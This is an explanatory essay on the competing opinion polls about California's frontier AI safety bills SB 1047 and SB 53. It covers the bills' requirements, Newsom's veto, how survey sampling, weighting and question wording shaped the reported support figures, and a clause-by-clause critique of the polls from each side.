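# Rival polls on California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, and whether public opinion mattered

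## The two bills and how to read a poll about them

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models, and a month later Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law on the same subject, SB 53. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills.

Support for SB 1047 ranged from 28% to 77% across four polls in 2024. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found 77% in favour in May. In July, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants stronger regulation of AI, found 59% (*California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*). In August, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), by the polling firm Bold Decision, found 28%. In September, a poll that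 AIPI wrote with Dean Ball, a policy researcher sceptical of AI regulation, found 62% (*2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*).

Public opinion rarely halves in one month and doubles in the next, so at least some of that spread must come from the pollsters' methods. Judging whether Newsom went against the voters takes some knowledge of the bill and of what a poll can measure.

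### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 would have covered very few companies. In the version sent to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. A company that adapted someone else's covered model would have come under the bill only if it spent more than $10 million on the extra training.

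SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; equally serious harm from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them; and other harms of similar gravity.

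Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and write and publish a safety plan, with sensitive parts blacked out. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm or materially help someone else cause it, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General and could not punish employees who took concerns to the authorities.

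The Attorney General could sue to enforce the bill. An employee who suffered retaliation could also ask a court for an injunction. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would be about $10 million and $30 million.

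In California, an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and helps its author pass it is called the bill's sponsor. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists three sponsors of SB 1047, all advocacy groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. A poll's sponsor is whoever pays for the poll. The two meanings are easy to confuse here because bill sponsors also took part in the argument over polls. Economic Security California Action, for example, put out a press release in September 2024 about a survey of 1,136 voters.

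Wiener amended the bill heavily on 15 August 2024, two weeks before the final votes. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the changes from the point of view of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where he worked. The amendments removed a proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have overseen developers from within the existing Government Operations Agency. They gave its main jobs, including adjusting the computing threshold and writing rules for auditors, to the agency itself, under a Board of Frontier Models that grew from five members to nine. They also required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance", and limited fines to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat.

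Three of the four polls began before that date. The timing matters most for Bold Decision's poll, which described a law creating "a new California state regulatory agency". The final text creates no such agency, but the version of the bill current in the week of the poll would have created a new division within an agency.

### What SB 53 changed

SB 53 covers the same subject as SB 1047 but drops most of its obligations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer that has crossed the same 10^26 computing threshold and has revenues above $500 million a year must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services,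 normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees in safety roles who report serious dangers. The bill does not require a shutdown switch or an outside audit, and it does not ban the release of a dangerous model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis calls the approach "very light-touch" and notes that the bill sets no standard for what the disclosures must contain. Only the Attorney General can enforce the main duties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Two of SB 1047's sponsors also sponsored SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The bills differ enough that a voter could sensibly favour one and oppose the other, so a poll on SB 1047 does not measure opinion on SB 53.

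The SB 1047 dates below come from Bustamante (2024), *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. Most of the SB 53 dates come from two legislative trackers, FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* and LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

- **7 February 2024:** Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- **18–22 May:** David Binder Research conducts the 77% poll. On 21 May the Senate passes the bill, 32 to 1.
- **9 July:** AIPI conducts the 59% poll.
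- **9–12 August:** Bold Decision conducts the 28% poll.
- **15 August:** Wiener amends the bill.
- **28–29 August:** The Assembly passes it, 48 to 16 (Wiener's office announced 49 to 15 on the day), and the Senate accepts the amended text, 30 to 9.
- **13–14 September:** AIPI and Ball conduct the 62% poll.
- **29 September:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047. He then asks a group of academics and policy experts to study how California should regulate such models.
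- **7 January 2025:** Wiener introduces SB 53, which the Senate passes on 28 May, 37 to 0.
- **17 June:** Newsom's expert group publishes its final report.
- **12–13 September:** The Assembly passes SB 53 and the Senate accepts the final text, 29 to 8.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2026.

### Why a veto in California is final

In principle, the Legislature can override a governor's veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with enough votes to meet that threshold but was six votes short of it in the Assembly.

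The vote margin hardly mattered, because the Legislature does not revive vetoed bills even when they passed with votes to spare. CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit newsroom that covers state politics, counted 189 vetoes that year and found that 170 of those bills had passed both chambers by more than two-thirds. The Legislature had last overridden the veto of a bill in July 1979, when Jerry Brown was governor, on a bill about banks selling insurance. Some accounts may give 1980 instead, but the override in February of that year restored only a single item of spending that Brown had struck out (Micheli, 2024, *Data on California Veto Overrides*).

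Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, told CalMatters that lawmakers avoid overriding vetoes out of party loyalty and self-protection, since a governor who has lost an override tends to veto more bills, especially those of the members who voted for it. Thad Kousser of the University of California, San Diego, suggested that legislators are also sometimes happy to let the governor kill a bill they did not want to vote against. If Kousser is right, a lopsided vote in the Legislature is weaker evidence than it seems that members wanted the bill to become law.

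Lawmakers usually respond to a veto by trying again. La (2026) reports in *Newsom shot down these proposals. They're back on his desk* that they did so with bills on immigrant students, data centers and public employees' pay. Wiener did the same with SB 53, a pared-down version of SB 1047.

### How to read the polls

A pollster questions a *sample*, a small number of people who stand in for everyone else. How the sample is chosen matters at least as much as its size. David Binder Research interviewed 800 people, using the voter file, the official list of registered voters, and contacting them by phone, email and text. CEPP (2026), a university poll on California's June 2026 primary, drew names at random from the same kind of list, so every voter had the same chance of selection.

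Many registered voters don't vote, so pollsters often try to restrict the sample to *likely voters*. CEPP kept people who said they were very or somewhat likely to vote, or who had already voted. David Binder Research looked at whether people had voted in the past and asked whether they planned to vote.

AIPI took its September sample from web panels. These are usually *opt-in*, meaning people sign up to answer surveys, often for a small reward, and the pollster picks from among them. People who never signed up can't be selected, and they may think differently from those who did. Online polls don't have to recruit this way. The Berkeley IGS Poll's *California Voter Opinions on Democracy* (2026) was also online, but its pollsters invited a random sample of registered voters.

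*Weighting* corrects a sample whose makeup doesn't match the population's. If men are half the electorate but only 40% of respondents, the pollster counts each man as 1.25 people and each woman as about 0.83. If 70% of the men and 50% of the women support a bill, weighting raises the reported support from 58% to 60%. AIPI weighted its September poll by education, gender, race, past vote and how engaged people were with the survey. Weighting corrects only the imbalances a pollster knows about. If people who join web panels are unusually worried about technology, or unusually keen on it, weighting by gender will not correct for that.

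The *topline* is the overall result for a question, and the *crosstabs* break the answers down by group. In AIPI's September poll, the topline was 62% support, and the crosstabs showed 68% support among Democrats.

Next to the topline there is usually a *margin of error*, the range within which chance differences between samples should keep a result 95% of the time. For a simple random sample of n people, with a share p giving some answer, it is

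1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

and pollsters quote it for p = 0.5, where it is widest. With 800 people that gives 3.5 percentage points, which is what David Binder Research reports. With Bold Decision's 1,005 it gives 3.1. AIPI's July poll had 1,000 respondents and yet a stated margin of 5.2. Heavy weighting is the usual reason for such a gap, because a sample in which some people count several times over carries less information than its size suggests. A margin of 5.2 is what about 355 people would give in a simple random sample.

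The combined margin of error for the difference between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. AIPI's results of 59% and 62% are three points apart with a combined margin of about six, so chance alone could explain the difference. The results of 28% and 77% are 49 points apart with a combined margin of under five, a gap far too large for chance to explain. The formula assumes random selection, which a web panel does not have, and it doesn't account for bias from question wording.

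The SB 1047 polls differ most visibly in their wording. A *two-sided question* gives arguments for and against before asking for an opinion. The one that AIPI and Ball wrote paired the opponents' warning that the bill would harm open-source AI with the supporters' warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Whoever writes such a question still has to choose which arguments to include and how strongly to word them.

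A *forced choice* makes people pick between the options on offer. Bold Decision asked whether AI safety policy was best handled at the federal or the state level, with no way to answer "both". It did allow "don't know", and 51% chose federal, 25% chose state and 24% were unsure. If the poll had left out "don't know" and the unsure had split like everyone else, support for federal rules would have risen 16 points, to 67% against 33% for state rules, without any change in public opinion.

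Campaigns also use polls to find out which of their arguments work. In a *message test*, an opponent of SB 1047 might tell people that the bill would drive startups out of California, then ask whether that makes them more or less likely to support it. The answers show how well the argument works, but they are poor evidence of what people thought before they heard it.

Critics often call a question like that a *push poll*, using the term loosely to complain about its wording. In the strict sense, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, push polls are "not surveys at all" but telemarketing in disguise, meant to sway large numbers of voters (AAPOR, 2022). Fox (1997), in *Push Polling*, gives a typical example, in which the caller asks whether you would still vote for a candidate if you knew that he or she had taken public money for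 personal profit. The number of people called is a good clue to whether a poll is a push poll. Roll Call's *Please Don’t Call It a Push Poll* (2017) objected to the label for a survey of 341 voters in a Virginia district, and calling so few people would be very unlikely to swing an election. None of the four SB 1047 polls reached much more than a thousand people in a state with millions of voters, so none was a push poll in the strict sense, however loaded its questions.

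Finally, *salience* is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, and so how likely it is to affect their vote. Asking about one issue alone does not measure salience, since people readily agree that something is important once a pollster has brought it up; 86% told David Binder Research that AI safety rules were an important priority for the state. Having people choose between issues measures it better. On 15 and 16 September 2025, just after the Legislature's final vote on SB 53, Emerson College Polling's *Governor Race 2026* (2025) asked Californians for the most important issue facing the state. The economy came first with 30%, followed by housing affordability with 22%, threats to democracy with 13%, immigration with 11% and crime with 9%. All other answers, including AI, made up the remaining 15%. Even AIPI, which has good reason to play up public concern, wrote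 beneath its 2024 results that AI was "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics".

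## Polls paid for by each side of SB 1047

Supporters of SB 1047 published most of the polling on it. In *Californians Want Controls on AI*, an opinion piece in favour of the bill, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) acknowledged that groups sympathetic to SB 1047 had commissioned or run the favourable polls, and that opponents dismissed the polls as biased for that reason. The opponents had their own poll, from the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

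Neither David Binder Research nor Bold Decision named its client in its published memo. Lovely identified both clients in The American Prospect in August 2024. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, had commissioned the Binder poll, and the Chamber had commissioned Bold Decision's. Economic Security Project Action, which also called itself a co-sponsor of the bill, hired YouGov for a national poll in September. AIPI ran three polls over the summer.

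| Pollster | Who was behind it | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Margin of error | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters, phone and online | ±3.5 | 77% | – |
| AIPI | AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians, online | ±5.2 | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 Californians, online | ±4.9 | 65% | 25% |
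| Bold Decision | California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters, online | ±3.1 | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI | AIPI | Published late August | Californians | ±4.2 | 70% | – |
| YouGov | Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, online | ±3.1 | 78% | 12% |

### One description, two polls

David Binder Research described the bill to voters in three sentences, without giving its number. The firm said that companies in California building "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" would have to test them for safety risks before release. If a system proved capable of catastrophic harm (the firm's examples were biological weapons, a power-grid shutdown and financial disruption), its developer would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The Attorney General could hold a company accountable for failing to do either.

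Nearly all of this is accurate, except that the bill would have applied to any developer doing business in the state, not only to "California companies". The larger problem is that the firm told voters about a benefit of the bill but not about the fines, the required shutdown switch or the new state division that the bill, as it then stood, would have created. Voters also heard no argument against it.

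Most of the 77% who approved did so strongly (55% of the whole sample), and support among Republicans was 73%. The memo gives no figure for opposition. Support rose to 82% after interviewers described the bill's core provisions, but the firm did not publish that description. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* cited "recent polling" for the claim that 82% of California voters supported those provisions.

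Four months later, YouGov gave voters across the United States almost exactly the same description. The full wording, in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), adds an opening sentence about a bill from the California Legislature that could have "national impacts". The rest is Binder's text, with "the proposal" changed to "the bill" and one comma added. By then Wiener had removed the new division, narrowed the fines and softened the standard of care, but the description was general enough to remain accurate.

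YouGov found 78% in favour, 12% against and 10% unsure. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), a press release, presented this as similar to Binder's 77%. The match shows that the result is repeatable, because Americans in September reacted to the description much as Californians had in May. It is not evidence of how Californians would have reacted to a fuller account of the bill or to its opponents' arguments.

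The 80% in the press release's headline came from YouGov's second question, which asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill. YouGov offered no "not sure" option, and 80% chose sign while 20% chose reject. AIPI had asked Californians nearly the same question in July but let them say they were unsure. In that poll, 52% wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were unsure. Leaving out the unsure gives 79% to 21%, almost exactly YouGov's result. Both polls could therefore describe the same public, with a third of people having no firm view.

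Campaigners then stretched the figure further. *Help spread the word!*, a web page recruiting influencers to support the bill, said that "80% of Americans support this common-sense regulation". YouGov had interviewed registered voters, and the 80% had chosen signing the bill over rejecting it. After the veto, the bill's sponsors listed "77% of California voters" as members of the coalition behind SB 1047, alongside trade unions and AI researchers, in a press release quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. Those voters had approved of a three-sentence description of the bill in May, before most of the public argument about it.

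Economic Security Project Action also cited a poll by the Latino Community Foundation, in which 75% of Latino voters in California supported SB 1047. The sponsors listed that foundation, too, among the bill's backers.

### AIPI's polls

AIPI started polling Californians on Wiener's ideas before SB 1047 existed. Its *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage* covers a survey of 1,105 people on 25 and 26 October 2023, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. AIPI ran it with Encode Justice, a youth group that later co-sponsored SB 1047. The survey was about SB 294, an outline of an AI safety law that Wiener had put forward the month before. Of those surveyed, 74% said AI companies should have to test and certify powerful models, and 7% said they should not.

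For SB 1047, AIPI wrote a two-sided question. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, promoted the results, and its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reproduces the July questionnaire. AIPI first told respondents that the bill would require companies developing advanced AI to run safety tests, and would make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had failed to take "appropriate precautions".

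Respondents then read arguments from both sides. Supporters said powerful models might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that California had to make sure developers were careful. Opponents said the bill would harm innovation, create needless red tape, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. They also accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering". After reading these arguments, 59% of respondents supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were not sure.

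AIPI next asked about eight parts of the bill, one at a time and without presenting arguments. Broad aims had the most support, with 74% backing safety measures to prevent hazardous capabilities and 73% backing an emergency shutdown capability. The Frontier Model Division, the bill's new state body, had the least support even in this poll by the bill's supporters, with 53% in favour, 13% against and 34% unsure. This may help explain why the Chamber's question opened with it.

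Support was also lower when AIPI asked what politicians should do. Although 59% said they supported SB 1047, only 47% wanted their own legislators to vote for it. Opposition also fell, from 20% to 15%, while "not sure" rose from 22% to 38%. Some supporters evidently did not feel they knew enough to tell a legislator how to vote.

In early August, AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reported 65% in favour and 25% against, with majorities among Democrats (72%), independents (62%) and Republicans (57%, up from 44% in July). Late in the month AIPI published a third poll, with 70% in favour, and warned in the headline that voters would blame Newsom for an AI catastrophe if he vetoed the bill. This poll's description of SB 1047, which The American Prospect quoted, was identical to July's.

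Support was 59%, 65% and 70% in the three polls, and Lovely later wrote that support for the bill rose over time. The first increase could be chance, because the combined margin of error for the July and early August polls is about seven points. The full 11-point rise is larger than chance would normally produce, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the bill was winning people over. Between July and early August, opposition also rose by five points, while the share who were unsure fell from 22% to about 10%. Among people who took a side, support was 75% in July and 72% in early August.

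Support for individual provisions on safety measures, cybersecurity rules, shutdown capabilities and liability also rose by nine or ten points each in under four weeks. Nothing in the news that month would obviously explain such similar increases. A simpler explanation would be a change in the mix of panel members or in how easily they could answer "not sure".

AIPI's wide margins of error suggest that its samples also needed heavy weighting, whereas weighting widened YouGov's margin only from 2.9 points to 3.1. AIPI's respondents therefore seem to have been rather different from the electorate it was trying to represent.

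### The Chamber's question, clause by clause

Bold Decision primed voters with claims about AI's benefits before it mentioned SB 1047. The memo by Rosenblatt, a partner at the firm, shows that the preceding question told voters that many people believed AI would benefit consumers in California and throughout the world. It also cited unnamed experts as saying that AI could bring the state $400 billion of investment and "up to 11 million new jobs" within five years. California has only about 18 million jobs in total. The firm then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% said it was very or somewhat important.

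The next screen described SB 1047 as a threat to all this. The screen's claims need to be checked against the bill's 3 July text, which was still current from 9 to 12 August. LegiScan lists no newer version until 19 August.

**"A new California state regulatory agency to determine how AI models can be developed."** The July text, as printed in LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division and a five-member board to supervise it, both inside the existing Government Operations Agency. Calling the division a new agency is loose but not absurd, since it would have been a new public body with its own staff and fees. The second half of the claim is less accurate. The division would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, published guidance and advised the Attorney General, but it could not have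 approved or refused a model. Its main rule-making power would have been to decide, from 2027, how much computing power brought a model under the law.

The July text already had the final bill's thresholds for training a model, 10^26 operations and $100 million, which were far too high to cover "small startup companies." Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the range of developers covered among the points the bill's opponents had misstated.

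The Chamber did have one weak argument. The July text also covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model (train it further on new data), and it set no minimum cost for that. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost $30 million, far more than a small startup could afford. But computing gets cheaper, and the division could have changed the threshold from 2027, so a founder could reasonably have worried about where it would end up. On 15 August, Wiener addressed that concern by adding a permanent minimum cost of $10 million, which Calvin explained no agency could change.

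The Chamber's figure of "tens of millions of dollars in fines" is right for a large developer but wrong for a small one. A first fine could not exceed 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, so a $20 million fine would require a model that had cost $200 million to train. No small startup can spend that much, so the Chamber's sentence is wrong to link fines of that size to small startups.

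The July bill was harsher on one point than its defenders made it sound. It allowed the Attorney General to seek a fine for any violation from 2026 onwards, whether or not anyone had come to harm. Wiener's August amendments added the requirement that a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. Lovely cited this limit when he countered the Chamber's question on 28 August, which was accurate for the amended bill but not for the July text.

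Bold Decision's poll used the phrase "if they don't implement orders from state bureaucrats," but the July text gave the division, a new state body, no power to issue orders to developers. The law itself set out the duties, a court would have decided on any fine, and developers had only to "consider" the division's guidance. *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (THE Journal, 2024) reports a more serious form of the complaint. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, had objected that the division would issue prescriptive guidance, backed by the threat of penalties before any harm, and that this was too inflexible for such a young technology. A critic could fairly have told voters that companies might face fines for falling short of safety duties that the division would help to interpret, but Bold Decision's wording grossly exaggerated that criticism.

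The firm said that "some" predicted companies would move away, "taking investment and jobs". Opponents did make this argument, and AIPI's question included it too. But leaving the state would have done a company little good, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. Researchers at leading AI companies told Lovely that the idea of an exodus was nonsense.

The most serious fault in Bold Decision's poll is that its description of SB 1047 does not mention safety, testing or catastrophic harm. A voter could have answered without learning what the bill was for. The firm presented only one side's argument, then asked for an opinion "given everything you just read". In response, 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

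Rosenblatt's summary also reports "great concern" among voters that laws such as SB 1047 might hold back innovation and hurt jobs, but none of the memo's five questions asked whether people had that concern. The firm told respondents that some people expected companies to leave, and then treated opposition to the bill as evidence that voters shared this worry.

Part of the question was out of date by the time the Chamber publicised the results, just before the Legislature's final votes. Wiener had removed the Frontier Model Division, and Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the amended bill as giving oversight and enforcement to the Attorney General. The Chamber could have known this when it publicised the results, although Bold Decision could not have when it wrote the questionnaire two weeks earlier.

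### The push-poll charge

Wiener called it the most "manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Teri Olle of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". The American Prospect, which collected these reactions, also quoted a Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill, who called the question "really badly biased". The Chamber got the poll into Politico's California newsletter without publishing the full results, then quietly added them to its website later that day. Lovely had meanwhile obtained the wording himself.

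Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted the parts about financial penalties. The bill does include those penalties, but the July text contains nothing about orders from bureaucrats. Its opening findings mention startups only in stating that the state should keep AI innovation and computing power accessible to them.

The Chamber's question was closer to a message test, which is a normal thing for a campaign to pay for. It was not a push poll in the strict sense, because Bold Decision questioned far too few people to sway opinion in the state. The Chamber went wrong in presenting the result as the public's opinion of SB 1047.

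Even as a message test, the poll was poorly designed. To learn whether an argument changes people's minds, a pollster has to ask them before and after they hear it, or give the argument to only half the sample, but Bold Decision asked only once. Olle and the strategist both mocked the Chamber for failing to reach a majority with such a loaded question, and 46% does look low for a description that included nothing good about the bill. But without a starting figure, nobody can tell whether the arguments turned many voters against the bill or hardly any.

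### AIPI by the same standard

Under its poll results, AIPI describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI and is looking for regulation. It says the field lacks an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it intends to fill the gap and "pressure lawmakers to take action". This mission gives AIPI a reason to ask questions likely to find public support. That doesn't make its numbers false, but the wording of its questions needs as close a reading as the Chamber's.

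AIPI's July question is much more balanced than Bold Decision's. It includes real arguments from both sides, with more from opponents than from supporters. The strategist who criticised the Chamber thought it "a much fairer question", but accepted that people could argue over which points it should have included. Its worst phrase is "fear mongering", which has opponents accuse supporters of bad faith, while supporters are given an argument about weapons and cyberattacks. Some opponents did talk that way, but a respondent with no opinion may well side with the people who sound more reasonable.

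A less visible flaw is that AIPI's description of SB 1047, which came before the arguments, made the bill sound milder than the one before the Legislature. AIPI told voters that the bill would make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm. Under the text current in July, the state could also have fined developers for breaking the rules even if no harm had occurred, and this was one of the industry's main objections.

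In early August AIPI polled on that difference and took the other side. Anthropic had written to the Assembly offering to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. According to the Center for AI Safety, the company wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, drop the checks on customers of large cloud providers, and remove fines for violations that led to neither harm nor an imminent risk to public safety. AIPI announced that only 17% of voters agreed with holding companies liable "after catastrophic harm occurs", while 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards beforehand. AIPI's summary of Anthropic's position omitted the exception for imminent risk and changed "harm" to "catastrophic harm". The position that AIPI said voters rejected is also close to the bill it had described to them in July, which 59% favoured.

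Other results from the same poll have similar problems. AIPI reported that 55% thought SB 1047 was good policy as it was and that a powerful technology called for putting safety first, while 23% thought the bill went too far and might chill innovation. Neither answer suited people who liked the bill but wanted one clause changed. AIPI also found that 51% opposed and 25% supported letting companies redact parts of their published safety plans, an issue few voters can have had a view on before being polled.

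Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the unamended bill. Ten days after the poll, Wiener amended the bill to remove the division, restrict the fines and let companies redact their safety plans. Majorities in AIPI's poll had opposed all three changes. The campaign for the bill continued, as did claims of overwhelming public support. If the early August results had measured firm opinions, the amendments should have made the bill less popular, but no poll tested whether they did. AIPI kept describing SB 1047 to respondents in the same words, so they had no way of noticing that the bill had changed.

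AIPI's press release misstates some of its July poll results. It describes support as "even higher" among Democrats, at 71%, and independents, at 51%, although 51% is lower than the overall 59%. It omits Republican support for the bill, which was 44%, but includes Republicans when reporting support for safety measures in general, a more popular idea. It reports 73% support for requiring companies to test large models, but the crosstabs published by the Future of Life Institute show 67%, and 73% is the result for the question about emergency shutdowns. It also puts tech workers' support for liability at 60%, while the crosstabs show 73%. That last error made the bill look less popular, so carelessness is a more likely explanation than spin, at least for the misplaced numbers.

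AIPI reported that 64% of tech workers supported SB 1047, a bill that much of their industry was fighting. This figure deserves more caution than the press gave it, because the crosstabs do not show how many of the 1,000 respondents worked in tech. If there were 100, the margin of error would be about ten points before accounting for weighting, and weighting as heavy as AIPI's would make it wider.

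AIPI published its questionnaire and crosstabs with its July results, so anyone can find these errors. David Binder Research published one description and a page of findings. AIPI's critics had enough material to challenge its polling, and in September Colson responded by writing the next set of questions with Dean Ball, a sceptic of the bill.

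## A poll written jointly by a supporter and a critic

Colson's co-author, Ball, was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and wrote a newsletter on AI policy. He was a serious opponent of SB 1047. In 2025, after he had served as an AI adviser in the White House, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* still introduced him as a "prominent SB 1047 critic".

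According to AIPI, the two men wrote the questions together after criticism of earlier polls that had found wide support for the bill. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that sided with the bill's supporters and relied on anonymous sources among them, describes the poll as their response to the Chamber of Commerce's. It calls the poll an "adversarial collaboration", meaning research designed jointly by people who disagree. Both accounts could be true, since supporters had reason to answer the Chamber's biased poll and to address doubts about their own credibility.

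Five days after the veto, Ball discussed the bill at length on Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues' *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, but nobody mentioned polls. The best clue to what he disliked in AIPI's earlier wording is how the joint poll changed it. The new wording dropped the phrase "fear mongering" from the opponents' case and added a state board, audits and lawsuits by the Attorney General to the description of the bill.

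### What voters read

AIPI surveyed 1,018 likely voters through online panels, in English only, on 13 and 14 September 2024. The margin of error was 3.5 points, compared with 5.2 for a July sample of about the same size, so the September sample seems to have needed much less weighting.

Respondents saw the bill's number and full title, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. They then read that it would set new requirements for developers of large AI models, including safety protocols, audits and certification of compliance. They also read that it would create a state board "to regulate these AI models" and let the Attorney General sue over violations.

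This description was fuller than any in the earlier polls, but it had faults that helped each side. The bill's official title, which respondents saw before any argument, contains both "safe" and "innovation." On the other hand, the description didn't say that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million, so respondents could not know how few companies it covered. The final text did include the board, with five members appointed by the governor and four by the Legislature, but the board would have overseen a state agency's rules and had no power to approve models.

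Next came the argument of the opponents, who feared that the bill would centralise power within the AI industry, particularly by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition, innovation and even safety research. The supporters' argument came last. They warned that future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and said that California had to make sure developers took precautions.

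Open-source AI was central to Ball's own case against SB 1047. He told Rozenshtein and colleagues that anyone can download an open-source model's weights, the numbers that define its capabilities, and adapt the model freely. The developer cannot monitor what people do with it. Ball could not see how companies could release much more capable open models under SB 1047 without unmanageable legal risk.

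The main question left out his other objections. He said nobody knew what "reasonable care" meant for a technology that was changing so fast, or when a model had "materially enabled" a disaster. He also thought that a bill covering every AI company with business in California was "approximately federal" in its reach.

The open-source argument is serious, but it was a poor choice as the only argument against the bill in a web survey because, unlike the danger of biological weapons, it needs explaining. Ball defined an open-source model even for a podcast audience interested in technology law, but the poll's main question contained no definition. To be persuaded, respondents also had to accept that a law aimed at the biggest developers would leave them more powerful, even though OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed it, as Astral Codex Ten pointed out.

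The joint question did not mention jobs or companies leaving the state, which had dominated the Chamber's question. It also left out the broader claim that SB 1047 would undermine Californian and American competitiveness, which the Carnegie Endowment attributed that month to the large developers and their trade associations. AIPI's July question, by contrast, had mentioned red tape and departing companies. The joint question thus described the bill more fully but made a narrower case against it, so its 62% support does not show that July's 59% held up against stronger opposing arguments.

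### The five results

| Question | Closer to the bill's supporters | Closer to its critics | Lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose SB 1047 | 62% support | 25% oppose | 37 |
| Whose arguments they agreed with more | 54% supporters | 28% opponents | 26 |
| Which side they agreed with, with prominent backers and critics named | 48% supporters | 33% critics | 15 |
| Which risk worried them more | 54% misuse by bad actors | 31% concentration of power | 23 |
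| Who should regulate AI | 47% California, if Congress does not act | 34% only the federal government | 13 |

The bill itself had the support of 68% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 53% of Republicans. Supporters' lead shrank when AIPI asked whose arguments people agreed with more. The opponents' case in that question included two new points, that laws should deal with AI's current harms and that the national government should handle long-term risks.

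It shrank again when respondents learned who was on each side. The supporters included Elon Musk, most of the Legislature, the Los Angeles Times, a large service workers' union, and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The critics included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco Mayor London Breed, and many startups and investors.

The party breakdown suggests that these names mattered. Among Democrats, the supporters' lead fell from 37 points (61% to 24%) to 18 (50% to 32%). Among Republicans, it fell only from 11 points to 9. Pelosi and Breed are both Democrats, while Musk had endorsed Donald Trump two months earlier, so a Democrat with no firm view of the bill had some reason to reconsider.

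But the names came with new arguments. Critics now warned of vague language and burdensome rules that would fall hardest on startups and smaller companies, an argument closer to the Chamber's case than anything in the main question. Supporters now also argued that the bill would keep California at the forefront of AI. Nobody can separate the effect of Pelosi's name from that of the worry about startups, because the same respondents saw both together.

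The drop from 62% to 48% also does not show that 14% of voters changed their minds. People can support a bill while thinking that its critics make better points, or while disliking its backers. Support had fallen by a similar amount within AIPI's July poll when AIPI asked how legislators should vote.

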